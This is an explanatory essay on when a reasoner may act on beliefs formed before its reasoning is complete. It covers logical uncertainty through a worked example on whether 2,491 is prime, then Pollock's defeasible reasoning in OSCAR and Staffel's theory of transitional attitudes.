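# Acting on the Conclusions of Unfinished Reasoning

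## What a reasoner has when it is stopped early

A reasoner often has to make a decision before it has finished reasoning. A chess player with a minute left on the clock has to move without examining most of the variations. A language model that works through a problem in writing can reach a length limit and have to answer based on its reasoning so far. Such a reasoner has to rely on an *interim belief*, the belief or degree of confidence it holds at a stage before its reasoning is complete. The philosopher John Pollock argued that the arguments a reasoner has constructed so far can provisionally justify a belief. Computer scientists design "anytime" algorithms, which give a usable answer whenever someone interrupts them and tend to give a better one the longer they run.

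Being unsure because you haven't finished thinking is different from being unsure because you lack evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer whose program an onlooker already knows. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they haven't seen. This is usually called *empirical* uncertainty, and they have to look at the coin to resolve it. They may also be unsure because they haven't had time to work out what the program does, such as computing whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. This is usually called *logical* uncertainty, and thought alone can and should change their mind because they already have all the information they need. Most real situations mix the two, but the uncertainty that comes from stopping early is logical.

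A reasoner who might stop early faces three questions that people easily confuse: whether to stop now, how much to trust the belief held at that point, and what action that belief supports. A deadline may settle only the first. Riskier actions require more trust, so even a belief that deserves a good deal of it may not support a risky action, and a doubtful belief may be enough when little is at stake.

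### Is 2,491 prime?

Suppose a reasoner wants to know whether 2,491 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it evenly except 1 and itself. It tries dividing by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The full check takes fifteen divisions, ending with 47, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 2,491 is just under 50.

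Suppose the reasoner also knows a few counts, but not which integers make them up. Of the 100 integers from 2,401 to 2,500, 10 are prime. Before doing any division, it therefore has reason to put the chance that 2,491 is prime at 10 in 100. This number is a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 (certain that the claim is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). The reasoner then divides 2,491 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and gets a remainder each time. Only 22 of the 100 integers leave a remainder in all four divisions, and they include all 10 primes, so the credence rises to 10/22, or about 45%. Later divisions eliminate more of the 22 integers.

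| Divisions done | Last divisor tried | Integers still in the running | Credence that 2,491 is prime | Total squared error over all 100 integers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 22 | 45% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 62.5% | 3.8 |
| 11 | 31 | 13 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 14 | 43 | 11 | 91% | 0.9 |
| 15 | 47 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The fifteenth division shows that 2,491 is 47 × 53 and therefore not prime. A reasoner that stopped after the fourteenth would have been 91% confident that it was prime.

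The credence does not rise in proportion to the effort spent, even in a procedure as orderly as this one. Dividing by 17 leaves it unchanged, because the smaller primes have already removed every multiple of 17 in the range, and the same is true of 43.

The credence should follow the counts because a reasoner with no knowledge bearing on a logical fact should go by the rate at which similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues include this rule among the marks of good reasoning, and it goes back at least to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1967. It gives about 10% for the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, as long as there is no efficient way to guess such digits. The rule no longer applies if the reasoner notices that 2,491 is 2,500 − 9, or 50² − 3², which factors immediately as (50 − 3)(50 + 3). The counts are then irrelevant, and a credence of 91% would be absurd. So an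 interim credence depends on the route the reasoner has taken and the background it brings, as well as on the question. For example, a reasoner without the exact counts might use the rule of thumb that about one integer in ln *n* is prime near *n*, and so start at 13% instead of 10%.

### False is not the same as unreasonable

To judge whether the 91% was a mistake, we need the idea of *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. A single credence can therefore be calibrated only as a member of a group.

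Here the group is the 11 integers that survive fourteen divisions, ten of which are prime. A reasoner that gives each of the 11 a 10/11 credence of being prime is exactly calibrated across the group, even though 2,491 is the one composite. The belief that 2,491 is prime was false, but holding it at 91% was reasonable given the work done. A reasoner could also be right but unreasonable, for example if it became certain after four divisions that 2,491 is not prime because it disliked the look of the number. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who is almost sure, without a reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 is using suspect methods, whatever the digit turns out to be.

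The last column of the table gives the reasoner's total error when the same policy is applied to every integer in the range. Each integer that a division has eliminated gets a credence of 0, and the rest get the tabled credence. The total is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for a prime, 0 for anything else). It falls at every stage shown, so thinking longer improved the reasoner's beliefs as a whole. But the gap for 2,491 itself widens from 0.10 to 0.91 before it closes, so thinking longer made this particular belief worse until the last step.

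A reasoner that never divides anything and gives each of the 100 integers in the example a credence of 10% is also perfectly calibrated, though it knows very little. An interim belief should therefore be judged on how well it separates true cases from false ones, as well as on calibration. The right credence also depends on how the number was chosen. If someone drew 2,491 at random from the range, 10/11 is the right figure after fourteen divisions. But the counts are a poor guide if a puzzle-setter chose it because it looks prime and isn't, and a reasoner with any suspicion of this should lower its credence.

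What the reasoner should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose it has stopped at 91%, and someone offers it $100 if 2,491 is prime against a penalty of $500 if it isn't. The expected gain is (10/11 × $100) − (1/11 × $500), or about $45, so the offer looks worth taking. With a penalty of $2,000, the same calculation gives an expected loss of about $91. The break-even credence is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the prize, which is 83% in the first case and 95% in the second. The same belief, equally trustworthy in both cases, therefore supports accepting the first offer and declining the second. Whether the reasoner should have stopped after fourteen divisions is a separate question. With $2,000 at stake and one short division left, choosing to stop would be silly however well calibrated the 91% was, but if a buzzer had stopped the reasoner, there would be no choice to criticise.

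### Probability that changes by thought alone

The British statistician I. J. Good saw early on that the theory needs a place for probabilities like these. *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) considers the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7. The claim can be proved or disproved, so its probability under the ordinary axioms is 1 or 0. But if nobody has done the calculation, it is natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10. Good considers it unfortunate that the theory rules out this judgment.

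Good suggests a small repair. In the ordinary theory, two equivalent propositions must have the same probability. His replacement axiom requires this only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. He thinks the rest of the theory can stay much the same, but its judgments now apply at a particular time. A claim gets probability 1 only once you have proved it. When a body of beliefs leads to a contradiction, the correct description is "now unreasonable", rather than unreasonable without qualification, as in the ordinary theory.

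That "now" matters in the 2,491 case because the reasoner's 91% after fourteen divisions became unreasonable only at the fifteenth, when the reasoner saw that "2,491 is prime" is equivalent to something false. Good later called probabilities of this kind "evolving", and then "dynamic", because they change as the reasoner thinks, without new evidence from outside.

Good points out that in applied mathematics and chess, people very often save time by assuming a theorem is true because they consider it very likely. His example is a familiar shortcut for estimating the limit of a sequence of numbers. You compute terms until the last three are close together, then take the latest as near enough to the limit. This doesn't prove that the limit is nearby, because the terms can change little for a while and then move further. You are therefore acting on an interim belief about where the calculation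 would have ended.

### The assumption that all the thinking is already done

Ordinary probability theory cannot accommodate dynamic probabilities because it assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows how this assumption follows from the theory's basic rules. Bayesians, who treat rational beliefs as credences that obey the laws of probability, start with a set of possibilities of which exactly one holds. Credences in the possibilities are never negative and add up to 1. The credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. A logical truth is true in all of them, so its credence is 1.

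For the claim that 2,491 is prime, this sum is 0 before the first division, because the rules of arithmetic allow no possibility in which the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result from another law of probability. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. In the logician's sense, 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of arithmetic, because it cannot be true while such a statement is false. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that 47 divides 2,491 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

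The rule for changing credences also causes trouble. Bayesians hold that credences should change by *conditionalization*: when you learn some evidence, you drop every possibility that conflicts with it and scale up the rest in proportion. If no evidence arrives, your credences should stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this rule against Einstein in 1915. He had a new theory of gravity and data about Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known for at least fifty years. After some derivations, he saw that his theory entailed the data and Newton's did not, and he rightly became more confident in his theory. But he had made no new observation, so under a strict reading of the rule, his added confidence was an error.

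There is a betting argument for the strict view. If you will pay $90 for a ticket that is worth $100 if 2,491 is prime, you have bought something that cannot pay out, and Bayesians traditionally treat openness to a sure loss as the sign of incoherent belief. The argument is weaker here than usual, because only someone who had done the fifteenth division, or had spotted the two squares, would know that the ticket was worthless. Avoiding every such loss can also be expensive. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's complaint that a person made to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

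The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several Bayesian replies, some of which loosen the rules. One version allows a reasoner to have no credence in some propositions, but any credence it does have in a logical truth must still be 1. A looser version allows a range of values, so long as the range includes 1. Loosening the rules this way helps somewhat with a person who has never thought about 2,491, but it is little help to someone who has done fourteen divisions and wants to assign a credence based on the result.

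Others keep the rules as a description of an ideal. They say it would be best if everyone's credences followed the rules, but that this doesn't imply a person with limited time ought to do anything in particular. This is a fair defence of the ideal, and idealizations such as frictionless planes are useful in science, but the ideal is a poor guide for a reasoner who is stopped early. The ideal credence that 2,491 is prime is 0. The reasoner began at 10% and was at 91% after fourteen divisions, so if we measure by distance from the ideal, it would have done better not to start.

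A few have given up the requirement itself. In 1967, Hacking proposed allowing credences below 1 in any logical truth, so that an implication constrains a reasoner's credences only once the reasoner knows of it. This permits a credence of 10/11, but also 1/2 or 1/1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues object to proposals of this type that relaxing the requirement until someone has proved the implication does not settle which probabilities to assign in the meantime.

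## Pollock's case for acting on provisional conclusions

John Pollock's account of what to believe while reasoning is unfinished relies on arguments instead of credences. He held that a reasoner should believe a claim if it has built an argument for the claim and nothing else it has worked out so far overturns that argument. He also wrote a program, OSCAR, that reasons this way. *The Theoretical Basis* describes OSCAR as a framework for a rational agent that adopts goals, looks for plans and acts on them, with one general-purpose reasoner handling most of these tasks.

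### Arguments and their defeaters

Most everyday reasons support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If a wall looks grey, you have a good reason to think it is grey, but it may be a white wall in dim light. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock calls such a conclusion *defeasible*, and he calls anything that would make it unreasonable a *defeater*. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, an object looks red to you, but a reliable colleague tells you it isn't. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. If you learn that red lamps are shining on the object, its red appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be red.

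OSCAR stores its reasoning in an *inference graph*, a diagram whose points stand for premises and conclusions. One type of arrow shows what the reasoner inferred from what, and another shows what defeats what. Each conclusion then gets a *defeat status*, which depends on four rules:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if it is a starting premise or has at least one undefeated argument behind it. Otherwise it is defeated.
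2. An argument is undefeated if every inference in it is undefeated, and not otherwise.
3. An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its inferences.
4. An argument is undefeated if no undefeated argument supports a defeater for any of its inferences.

Pollock illustrates the rules with an example about swans. Suppose a reasoner starts with the following facts and never receives any others. All the swans it has observed are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and ornithologists are reliable about birds. Simon, who is also reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. The reasoner builds three arguments from these facts, one at a time.

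| Stage | Argument added | "All swans are white" | "Not all swans are white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the observed swans are white, so all swans are white. | Undefeated | Not yet considered |
| 2 | Herbert is an ornithologist and says that not all swans are white, so not all are. | Defeated | Defeated |
| 3 | Simon says that Herbert is incompetent, so Herbert's word is no guide here. | Undefeated | Defeated |

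At stage 3 the reasoner can apply the rules in order. Nothing attacks the argument from Simon's remark, so it is undefeated. It undercuts and so defeats the argument from Herbert's remark. The argument from the observed swans now has no undefeated attacker, so its conclusion is undefeated again.

Stage 2 is harder because each of the two arguments rebuts the other, so the reasoner can't work out the status of either without already having the status of the other. Pollock considers every way of labelling the graph that obeys the rules. There are two here, one favouring the observed swans and one favouring Herbert. An argument counts as undefeated only if every labelling marks all of its steps as undefeated. If the two arguments are equally strong, both fail, and the reasoner should have no opinion about swans. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, uses a choice of picnic site and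 a medical diagnosis to show that what to do without an opinion depends on the stakes. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock's System*, distinguishes conclusions that are *provisionally defeated*, which only some labellings mark as defeated, from those that are defeated *outright*, which no labelling marks as undefeated. Herbert's claim is provisionally defeated at stage 2 and can still block the rival conclusion, but at stage 3 it is defeated outright and no longer can.

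Pollock never settled on a final treatment of such loops. Prakken and Horty describe one difficulty in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. Under his rules from the mid-1990s, two witnesses who call each other unreliable affect the rest of the graph differently from three witnesses in a circle who each call the next unreliable. Pollock later found this counterintuitive and revised the rules again in 2009. The choice of rules matters little for his case for acting on provisional conclusions, which needs only some reasonable way to assign statuses to an unfinished graph.

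When something defeats a conclusion, OSCAR flags the conclusion as defeated but continues to reason from it. This matters when the last step of each of two long arguments defeats an early step of the other. A reasoner that abandoned defeated arguments would finish one of them, give up on the other, and never discover that both fail. OSCAR runs in a loop, drawing a conclusion and then recomputing the defeat statuses.

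### Why the reasoning never finishes

Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, argues that a reasoner cannot rule out every defeater before it believes anything if its language is at least as expressive as first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". He thinks an agent needs such a language to use science and mathematics. The logician Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether a proof of it exists. A defeater also needs an argument to support it, so no procedure can determine in every case whether a defeater exists.

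A computer can list the provable sentences of first-order logic one after another, so a search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but otherwise it may run forever without establishing that there is none. If a reasoner has inferred *P* defeasibly, a proof of not-*P* would defeat the inference. A reasoner that waits until it is certain that no such proof exists may wait forever, even if *P* is a good conclusion. If it doesn't wait, it will sometimes believe things that it later has to give up. According to Pollock, the other programs for defeasible reasoning avoided this choice by using weaker logics in which every search ends, but these logics can express very little.

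Church's theorem applies to methods that have to work for every question. Particular questions can still be easy to settle. For example, fifteen divisions are enough to determine whether 2,491 is prime. A deadline causes much the same trouble even in a weaker logic, because a search that is sure to end may still take longer than the agent has. But because of the theorem, faster computers can't remove the problem altogether.

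A reasoner that can't wait must be ready to change its mind both when it gets new information and when it reasons further from the information it already has. The swan reasoner gave up its belief at stage 2 and readopted it at stage 3 without learning anything new about swans, Herbert or Simon. In a longer paper, also called *OSCAR*, Pollock describes such reasoning as *doubly defeasible* and notes that most earlier work had dealt only with conclusions overturned by new information.

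### Justified now, warranted in the end

Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it is undefeated given the arguments the reasoner has built so far. It is *warranted* if it would be undefeated given every possible argument from the same premises and rules of inference. If the three arguments about swans are the only relevant ones, "All swans are white" is warranted throughout but justified only at stages 1 and 3. The reasoner was closer to the warranted position at stage 1 than after more thought at stage 2. A warranted conclusion can also be false. Australia has black swans, but a reasoner with no information about them could think forever without discovering this.

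A purely deductive reasoner never has to withdraw anything, so its stock of conclusions only grows towards the full set. A defeasible reasoner may at any stage hold some conclusions that are unwarranted and lack others that are warranted. Pollock compares this to a wobbling soap bubble, which bulges past its final shape in some places and falls short of it in others until the wobbles die down. In *How to reason defeasibly* (1992), he turned the idea into a criterion for reasoners, which he called *i.d.e.-adequacy*. A reasoner is i.d.e.-adequate if it meets two conditions for every proposition *p* in which it is interested:

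1. If *p* is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which *p* is justified, and *p* remains justified at every later stage.
2. If *p* is unwarranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage at which *p* is unjustified, and *p* remains unjustified at every later stage.

Both clauses are necessary, because a reasoner could satisfy the first just by believing everything, or the second just by believing nothing. Pollock reports a proof that OSCAR's two-operation loop satisfies both, given some assumptions about the reasons supplied to it and about the part of the program that builds arguments.

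But neither clause sets a deadline for the last change of mind, a weakness common to standards that apply only in the limit. Nor can a reasoner always recognise that a belief has settled. If it could, it could list all the warranted propositions without ever listing a wrong one, and no procedure can do that for a reasoner that uses first-order logic. OSCAR's speed in practice doesn't fill this gap, because it was measured on problems in deduction, where nobody has to withdraw a proof once they have found it. On 212 problems from a standard library, OSCAR was on average 40 times faster than Otter, one of the most successful theorem provers of the time. It also solved 16 problems that Otter could not, while Otter solved 3 that it could not.

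### "Innocent until proven guilty"

Pollock's argument for acting on provisional conclusions starts from the purpose of reasoning, which is to help us decide what to do. If the reasoning has no end, the agent can't wait for it to finish before deciding, so it has to act on what it is justified in believing at the time. It will occasionally do things that it wouldn't have done with more time to think, but Pollock does not consider this irrational. Agents make some mistakes because they haven't seen something and others because they haven't had time to work something out, and he thinks no clever engineering could eliminate either kind. In *The Theoretical Basis*, he describes provisional conclusions as "innocent until proven guilty", meaning that it is reasonable to believe them and act on them even though the agent can't prove that it will never have to retract them.

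The argument works against a sceptic who rejects any belief that further thought might overturn, because rejecting all such beliefs would leave an agent with almost nothing to act on. It is less convincing as a case for acting on a plain belief in *p*. An agent at a deadline may also know roughly how long it has been thinking. It could act on the more cautious opinion that it has found one argument for *p* and hasn't yet looked for objections. Both opinions are available in time, so the need to act doesn't favour either.

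The comparison with missing information is also weaker than it looks. We excuse a driver who couldn't see a car hidden around a corner, but not one who didn't look. Likewise, lack of time excuses an agent only if it couldn't check, as with the buzzer in the 2,491 example.

### When the search has barely begun

Courts also presume innocence, but an acquittal carries weight partly because the prosecutor had a chance to make a case. Pollock's definition of justification doesn't require a similar search for defeaters. If one reasoner built an argument for *p* a second ago and hasn't looked for defeaters, and another has the same argument and has looked for a year without finding any, *p* is justified for both. The second reasoner's search leaves it with a larger inference graph, but defeat status depends only on the arguments and defeaters a reasoner has found, so a long search that finds nothing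 relevant makes no difference.

The 2,491 example shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Pollock accepts a rule called the *statistical syllogism*, under which you may defeasibly infer that something is a *B* if it is an *A* and the probability of an *A* being a *B* is high. After fourteen divisions, 2,491 is one of eleven integers not yet ruled out, ten of which are prime. The reasoner can therefore infer that 2,491 is prime. If it has built no other argument, this conclusion is undefeated and so justified.

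Now suppose the reasoner also has a list of the eleven integers and thinks a little longer. The same argument applies to each integer, yet one of them isn't prime. If the other ten are all prime, 2,491 must be the exception. Each of the eleven conclusions now has a rebutting defeater built from the other ten, so all eleven are defeated together. The reasoner should believe only that 2,491 is very likely to be prime. Pollock treats a fair lottery with a million tickets the same way, because there is an equally good argument that each ticket will lose.

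He says the difference matters because someone justified in believing that their ticket would definitely lose should refuse to buy it whatever the prize. But a $1 ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion is plainly worth buying. By the same reasoning, someone justified in believing outright that 2,491 is prime should accept a bet on it whatever the penalty. They should even risk the $2,000 penalty for a $100 prize, which is a losing bet at a credence of 10/11. The reasoner that has built only its first argument would be acting on a justified belief if it took this bet, even though it already had everything it needed to see the problem.

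Pollock would probably answer that its belief was still reasonable at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objects that Pollock has no standard for such claims except intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to each case. Pollock accepts intuition as the ultimate test of his rules. Intuition may be good enough for deciding which arguments defeat which in a small graph like the one about swans. But intuitions about small graphs are poor evidence of how often a conclusion is true when a reasoner has only started to look for objections to it.

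### Replies within Pollock's framework

Pollock has an answer to the bet on 2,491, because he requires stronger support for answers to more important questions. OSCAR gives each question a degree of interest, which reflects the importance of the goal behind it, and an answer is adequate only if its support is at least as strong as that interest. With $2,000 at stake, a 10/11 chance may not be strong enough. OSCAR also works on more important questions first, so they are likely to get more scrutiny before a deadline.

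This helps when the known reasons are weak, but not when they are strong and the search for objections has been short. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) says that, in the absence of other relevant arguments, the degree to which an argument justifies its conclusion is the minimum of the degrees of justification of its premises and the strengths of its reasons. The calculation doesn't include the time spent looking for defeaters. Pollock also decides that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion can still reduce its degree of justification, which he had previously denied. A reasoner that has found a weak objection should therefore be less confident, but the calculation doesn't lower the confidence of one that hasn't looked for objections. Pollock came to think his 1995 treatment of strength was wrong, and said only that its 2002 replacement,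 or a minor variation of it, might be correct.

An agent also can't use degrees of justification as betting odds. Pollock considers a pollster who surveys 100 people and is 99% sure of each recorded answer. If degrees of justification worked like probabilities and the answers were independent, she could be only 37% sure that all 100 records were right. He thinks it would be absurd for this to stop her from reporting her totals. Under the weakest-link principle, her confidence in the whole set stays at 99%. But if each record really has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, sets like hers will be entirely right only 37% of the time, and anyone who bets on them as if they were 99% likely to be right will lose heavily. Pollock can reply that degrees of justification aren't probabilities, and that an agent should choose between plans using separate beliefs about probabilities. But those beliefs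 are also provisional, so the question of how thoroughly the agent has checked them comes up again.

His best reply may be one he doesn't spell out. Pollock allows an agent to discover that a type of inference is unreliable in certain circumstances, and this discovery is an undercutting defeater. Those circumstances could include haste. If an agent finds that most of the conclusions it reaches within a second on some type of problem later turn out to be wrong, it has an undercutting defeater for the next conclusion it reaches that quickly. Pollock also thought that people can examine and redirect some of their own thinking, according to a summary in *Publications* (Pollock 2013), an annotated list of his work. So his framework can take account of how thorough a search was, if the agent treats this as one more fact to reason about. But the agent needs a record of how similar conclusions fared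 and time to build the argument from that record. Until it has built that argument, its hasty conclusion remains justified.

An agent may have no time for explicit reasoning, so Pollock's design includes what he calls "quick and inflexible" modules, shortcuts that produce approximate answers without it. If explicit reasoning later contradicts a module's answer, a rational agent should follow the reasoning. The modules let the agent act early, but its safety then depends on how reliable they are in its surroundings. The version of OSCAR described in *The Theoretical Basis* had a place for these modules but didn't yet contain any.

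Pollock also makes plans provisional. An agent can never be sure that it won't find a better plan later, so Pollock doesn't require it to find the best one. It should adopt a good plan on the assumption that nothing will interfere, repair the plan if it discovers a threat, and replace the plan if it finds a better one. For example, you can accept an invitation to a conference once you have a rough plan to fly there and rent a car, and leave the details until later. Acting on a hasty conclusion does less harm this way, as long as the agent can still change course when it discovers the mistake. That is usually true of a conference trip, which you can cancel, but not of a bet on 2,491 once someone has done the fifteenth division.

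## Staffel's theory of opinions formed during reasoning

Pollock treats a conclusion that nothing has yet defeated as an ordinary belief, which the reasoner can act on. Julia Staffel, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks that opinions held partway through reasoning serve a different purpose from conclusions and should be judged by a different standard. She introduced this theory in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019) and developed it in several later papers and a book, *Unfinished Business* (2025). Palmira's encyclopedia entry *Provisional attitudes* traces the general idea to Kant's lectures on logic, which contrast provisional judgments with the determinate ones that end an inquiry.

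### A detective changes her mind

In Staffel's main example, Manny has committed a murder and planted evidence to frame Fred. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and becomes 90% confident that Fred did it. She then goes through the same evidence more carefully, notices details that don't fit, and concludes that Manny's planted clues misled her. Her confidence in Fred's guilt falls to 2%, although she has gathered no new evidence.

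Staffel calls the 90% credence a *transitional attitude*, an opinion about a possible answer that a reasoner holds before it has finished working out how its evidence bears on the question. The 2% credence is a *terminal attitude*, which a reasoner forms as the conclusion of that work.

A thinker can form a terminal attitude without being confident, and can keep investigating afterward. In another version of the story, Fletcher finishes going through the evidence with a credence of 50% that someone framed Fred, then returns to the crime scene to look for more. Her credence is terminal because she has learned what she can from the evidence she already has. An attitude can also be terminal for one question while a larger one stays open. For example, Fletcher may conclude that Fred didn't drop the filtered cigarette butts at the scene, because she has only seen him smoke filterless cigarettes,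 and still be unsure who the murderer is.

According to Staffel, rational people typically treat the two kinds of attitude differently. They keep a conclusion until they get new information or suspect a mistake, but a transitional attitude can change at any moment. They adjust related opinions to fit a conclusion, but doing this for an opinion that may not last would waste effort. They are also more willing to act on conclusions and assert them. If someone asks Fletcher early on who the killer is, she will probably say she hasn't worked it out yet.

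### Why belief is different

In 2019, Staffel held that credences and suspended judgments can be transitional but that outright beliefs can't. She relied on the philosopher Jane Friedman's argument that believing an answer means treating the question as settled, so it is incoherent to believe an answer while still inquiring into the question. On this view, a reasoner that believes outright that 2,491 is prime treats the question as settled and has no reason to do the fifteenth division, while a reasoner with a credence of 91% can still treat it as open.

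People say things like "I think it was Fred, but I'm still checking", which is hard to reconcile with Friedman's view. Staffel says that readers who disagree with Friedman can use their own theory of belief in Staffel's framework, and she has since returned to the question herself. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists a 2025 article by her on whether it can be rational to believe an answer before finishing deliberation. Its title, "Are there transitional beliefs? – I think so?", suggests that her answer is a tentative yes.

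### A standard for unfinished reasoning

Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of justification. You have *propositional* justification for an opinion if your evidence supports it, even if you have never considered the opinion. You have *doxastic* justification for an opinion if you hold it, your evidence supports it, and you base it on that evidence in the right way.

Fletcher's evidence as a whole supported Fred's innocence from the start, so her initial 90% credence in his guilt had neither propositional nor doxastic justification. But it was a sensible reaction to a first look at the evidence. Staffel compares her with a second Fletcher, who sees that the evidence seems to point to Fred but puts the probability of his guilt at 2%, because her policy is to infer the opposite of whatever seems best supported. The second Fletcher is plainly less rational, yet under the usual distinction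 her credence has propositional justification and the sensible Fletcher's has none.

Staffel argues that judging a transitional attitude by the evidence the reasoner has considered so far doesn't solve the problem, because Fletcher may already have considered all of it, but too superficially to notice the inconsistencies. Bayesian rules don't help either, since they require full confidence in every logical truth at every stage.

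Staffel (2021), in *Pro tem rationality*, therefore proposes a separate standard for the time being, which is what "pro tem" means. Staffel, in *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* (2021), gives three conditions for a transitional attitude to be rational:

1. The reasoner is using a permissible method to settle the question.
2. The attitude fits both the evidence the reasoner has considered so far and the way the reasoner has considered it.
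3. The reasoner properly bases the attitude on that evidence and that way of considering it.

The sensible Fletcher meets all three conditions, but the contrarian one doesn't, because always inferring the opposite isn't a permissible method. As Palmira explains, an attitude that meets the first two conditions is propositionally rational pro tem, and meeting the third makes it doxastically rational too.

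Staffel judges conclusions by *pro toto* rationality, which depends on a complete assessment of the reasoner's relevant evidence. She leaves open how demanding this standard is. On a strict version, a conclusion must follow from correct reasoning about all the evidence, while a looser version allows some shortcuts, depending on the stakes and the reasoner's resources.

Palmira illustrates the pro tem standard with a diner, Sarah, who adds up a large restaurant bill in her head and is rationally 35% confident of the total. Her confidence rises to 60% when she gets the same total on paper, and to 80% when she gets it again on a calculator. It is plausible that her confidence should rise, but the three conditions don't explain why 35% is better than 50%. Staffel calls her definition schematic, and her book has a chapter on filling in each of the first two conditions. In the 2,491 example, the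 confidence levels come from counting the remaining integers, but most reasoning has no similar counts to use.

### Suspending judgment before the thinking is done

The pro tem standard also explains how it can be rational to have no opinion when your evidence already contains the answer. In *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024), Staffel imagines that Fletcher is waiting for a DNA result due tomorrow and decides not to think about the case until then. Her evidence already points to the gardener, but she would need another couple of hours of thought to see this.

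The philosopher Matt McGrath distinguishes *suspending judgment*, which is putting off making up your mind, from *being agnostic*, which is having a middling degree of confidence. The coming DNA result gives Fletcher a good reason to suspend judgment. But on traditional theories, which McGrath wants to keep, tomorrow's evidence can't justify her middling confidence today, and today's evidence supports high confidence that the gardener did it. Staffel answers that Fletcher's agnosticism is transitional, so it can be rational at this stage of her reasoning.

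Staffel contrasts Fletcher with Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion from part of his evidence and overlooks another part that undermines it. Both detectives have failed to see what their evidence shows, but Tupper has drawn a conclusion, so she judges his belief by all his evidence and finds it unjustified. Under Pollock's definitions, however, the belief is justified for now, though not warranted, if Tupper hasn't yet built the argument from the evidence he overlooked.

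### Acting before the conclusion

Staffel allows acting on a transitional attitude only in some cases. In her 2019 paper, she says we are generally reluctant to base decisions and assertions on transitional credences "unless we are forced to do so", for example because time is short or we don't know how to finish deliberating. Her 2021 paper on higher-order evidence also allows actions that have little or no downside however the deliberation turns out. For example, Fletcher can stop Fred from destroying evidence or influencing witnesses before she has decided whether he is guilty, since this does little harm even if he is innocent.

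In Staffel's deadline case, a beginning logic student called Una has to say in a test whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Una starts out 50% confident that it is, and writing out a truth table raises her confidence to 80%. She begins a proof to check her work, runs out of time and quickly writes "tautology". The deadline forces her to answer, but her 80% confidence is still not a conclusion, and she may well finish the proof later.

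These remarks mainly describe what rational people typically do. Staffel says the subject needs more careful investigation, and she doesn't offer a rule for deciding when an interim opinion is good enough to act on. She explains the reluctance by noting that people who are still deliberating expect further thought to improve their opinion. She also cites a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which implies that it is worth using all your available evidence if getting and processing it takes no time or other resources. At a deadline, further thought takes time Una can't spare, so the theorem gives her no reason to leave the question blank. Whether she should answer depends on the marking scheme. If a right answer earns one mark and a blank earns nothing, writing "tautology" when she is 80% confident is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer loses her fewer than four marks.

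Pollock and Staffel would therefore both let a reasoner act when time runs out, but on different attitudes. After fourteen divisions, Pollock's reasoner can act on the plain belief that 2,491 is prime. Staffel's reasoner has a credence of 91%, which it knows is provisional, so whether it takes a bet can depend on the penalty for losing. When nothing forces a decision, her reasoner would normally keep thinking unless little would be lost by acting.

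Her second condition can also take into account how thoroughly a reasoner has looked for objections, which Pollock's definition of justification leaves out. A longer search is a different way of considering the evidence, so it can make a different credence rational, though her schema doesn't specify how different.

### Objections and replies

Staffel herself asks whether transitional and terminal attitudes are different kinds of thing. Suppose a reasoner finishes with a credence of 70%, then suspects an error and reopens the question. The reasoner still seems to have the same credence. In 2019, Staffel accepted this and said that one kind of attitude can play two roles. In 2021, she compared the two to species of the same genus. She goes further in her description of *Unfinished Business*, where she calls transitional attitudes "a new attitude type".

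Staffel distinguishes terminal from transitional attitudes by their role in the reasoning, not by their stability, and she says the boundary isn't sharp. She accepts that an opinion formed near the end of careful reasoning may be more stable, and more fit to act on, than a hasty conclusion. If a less careful student than Una did the same truth table and stopped there, satisfied, that student's attitude would be terminal, while Una's is transitional.

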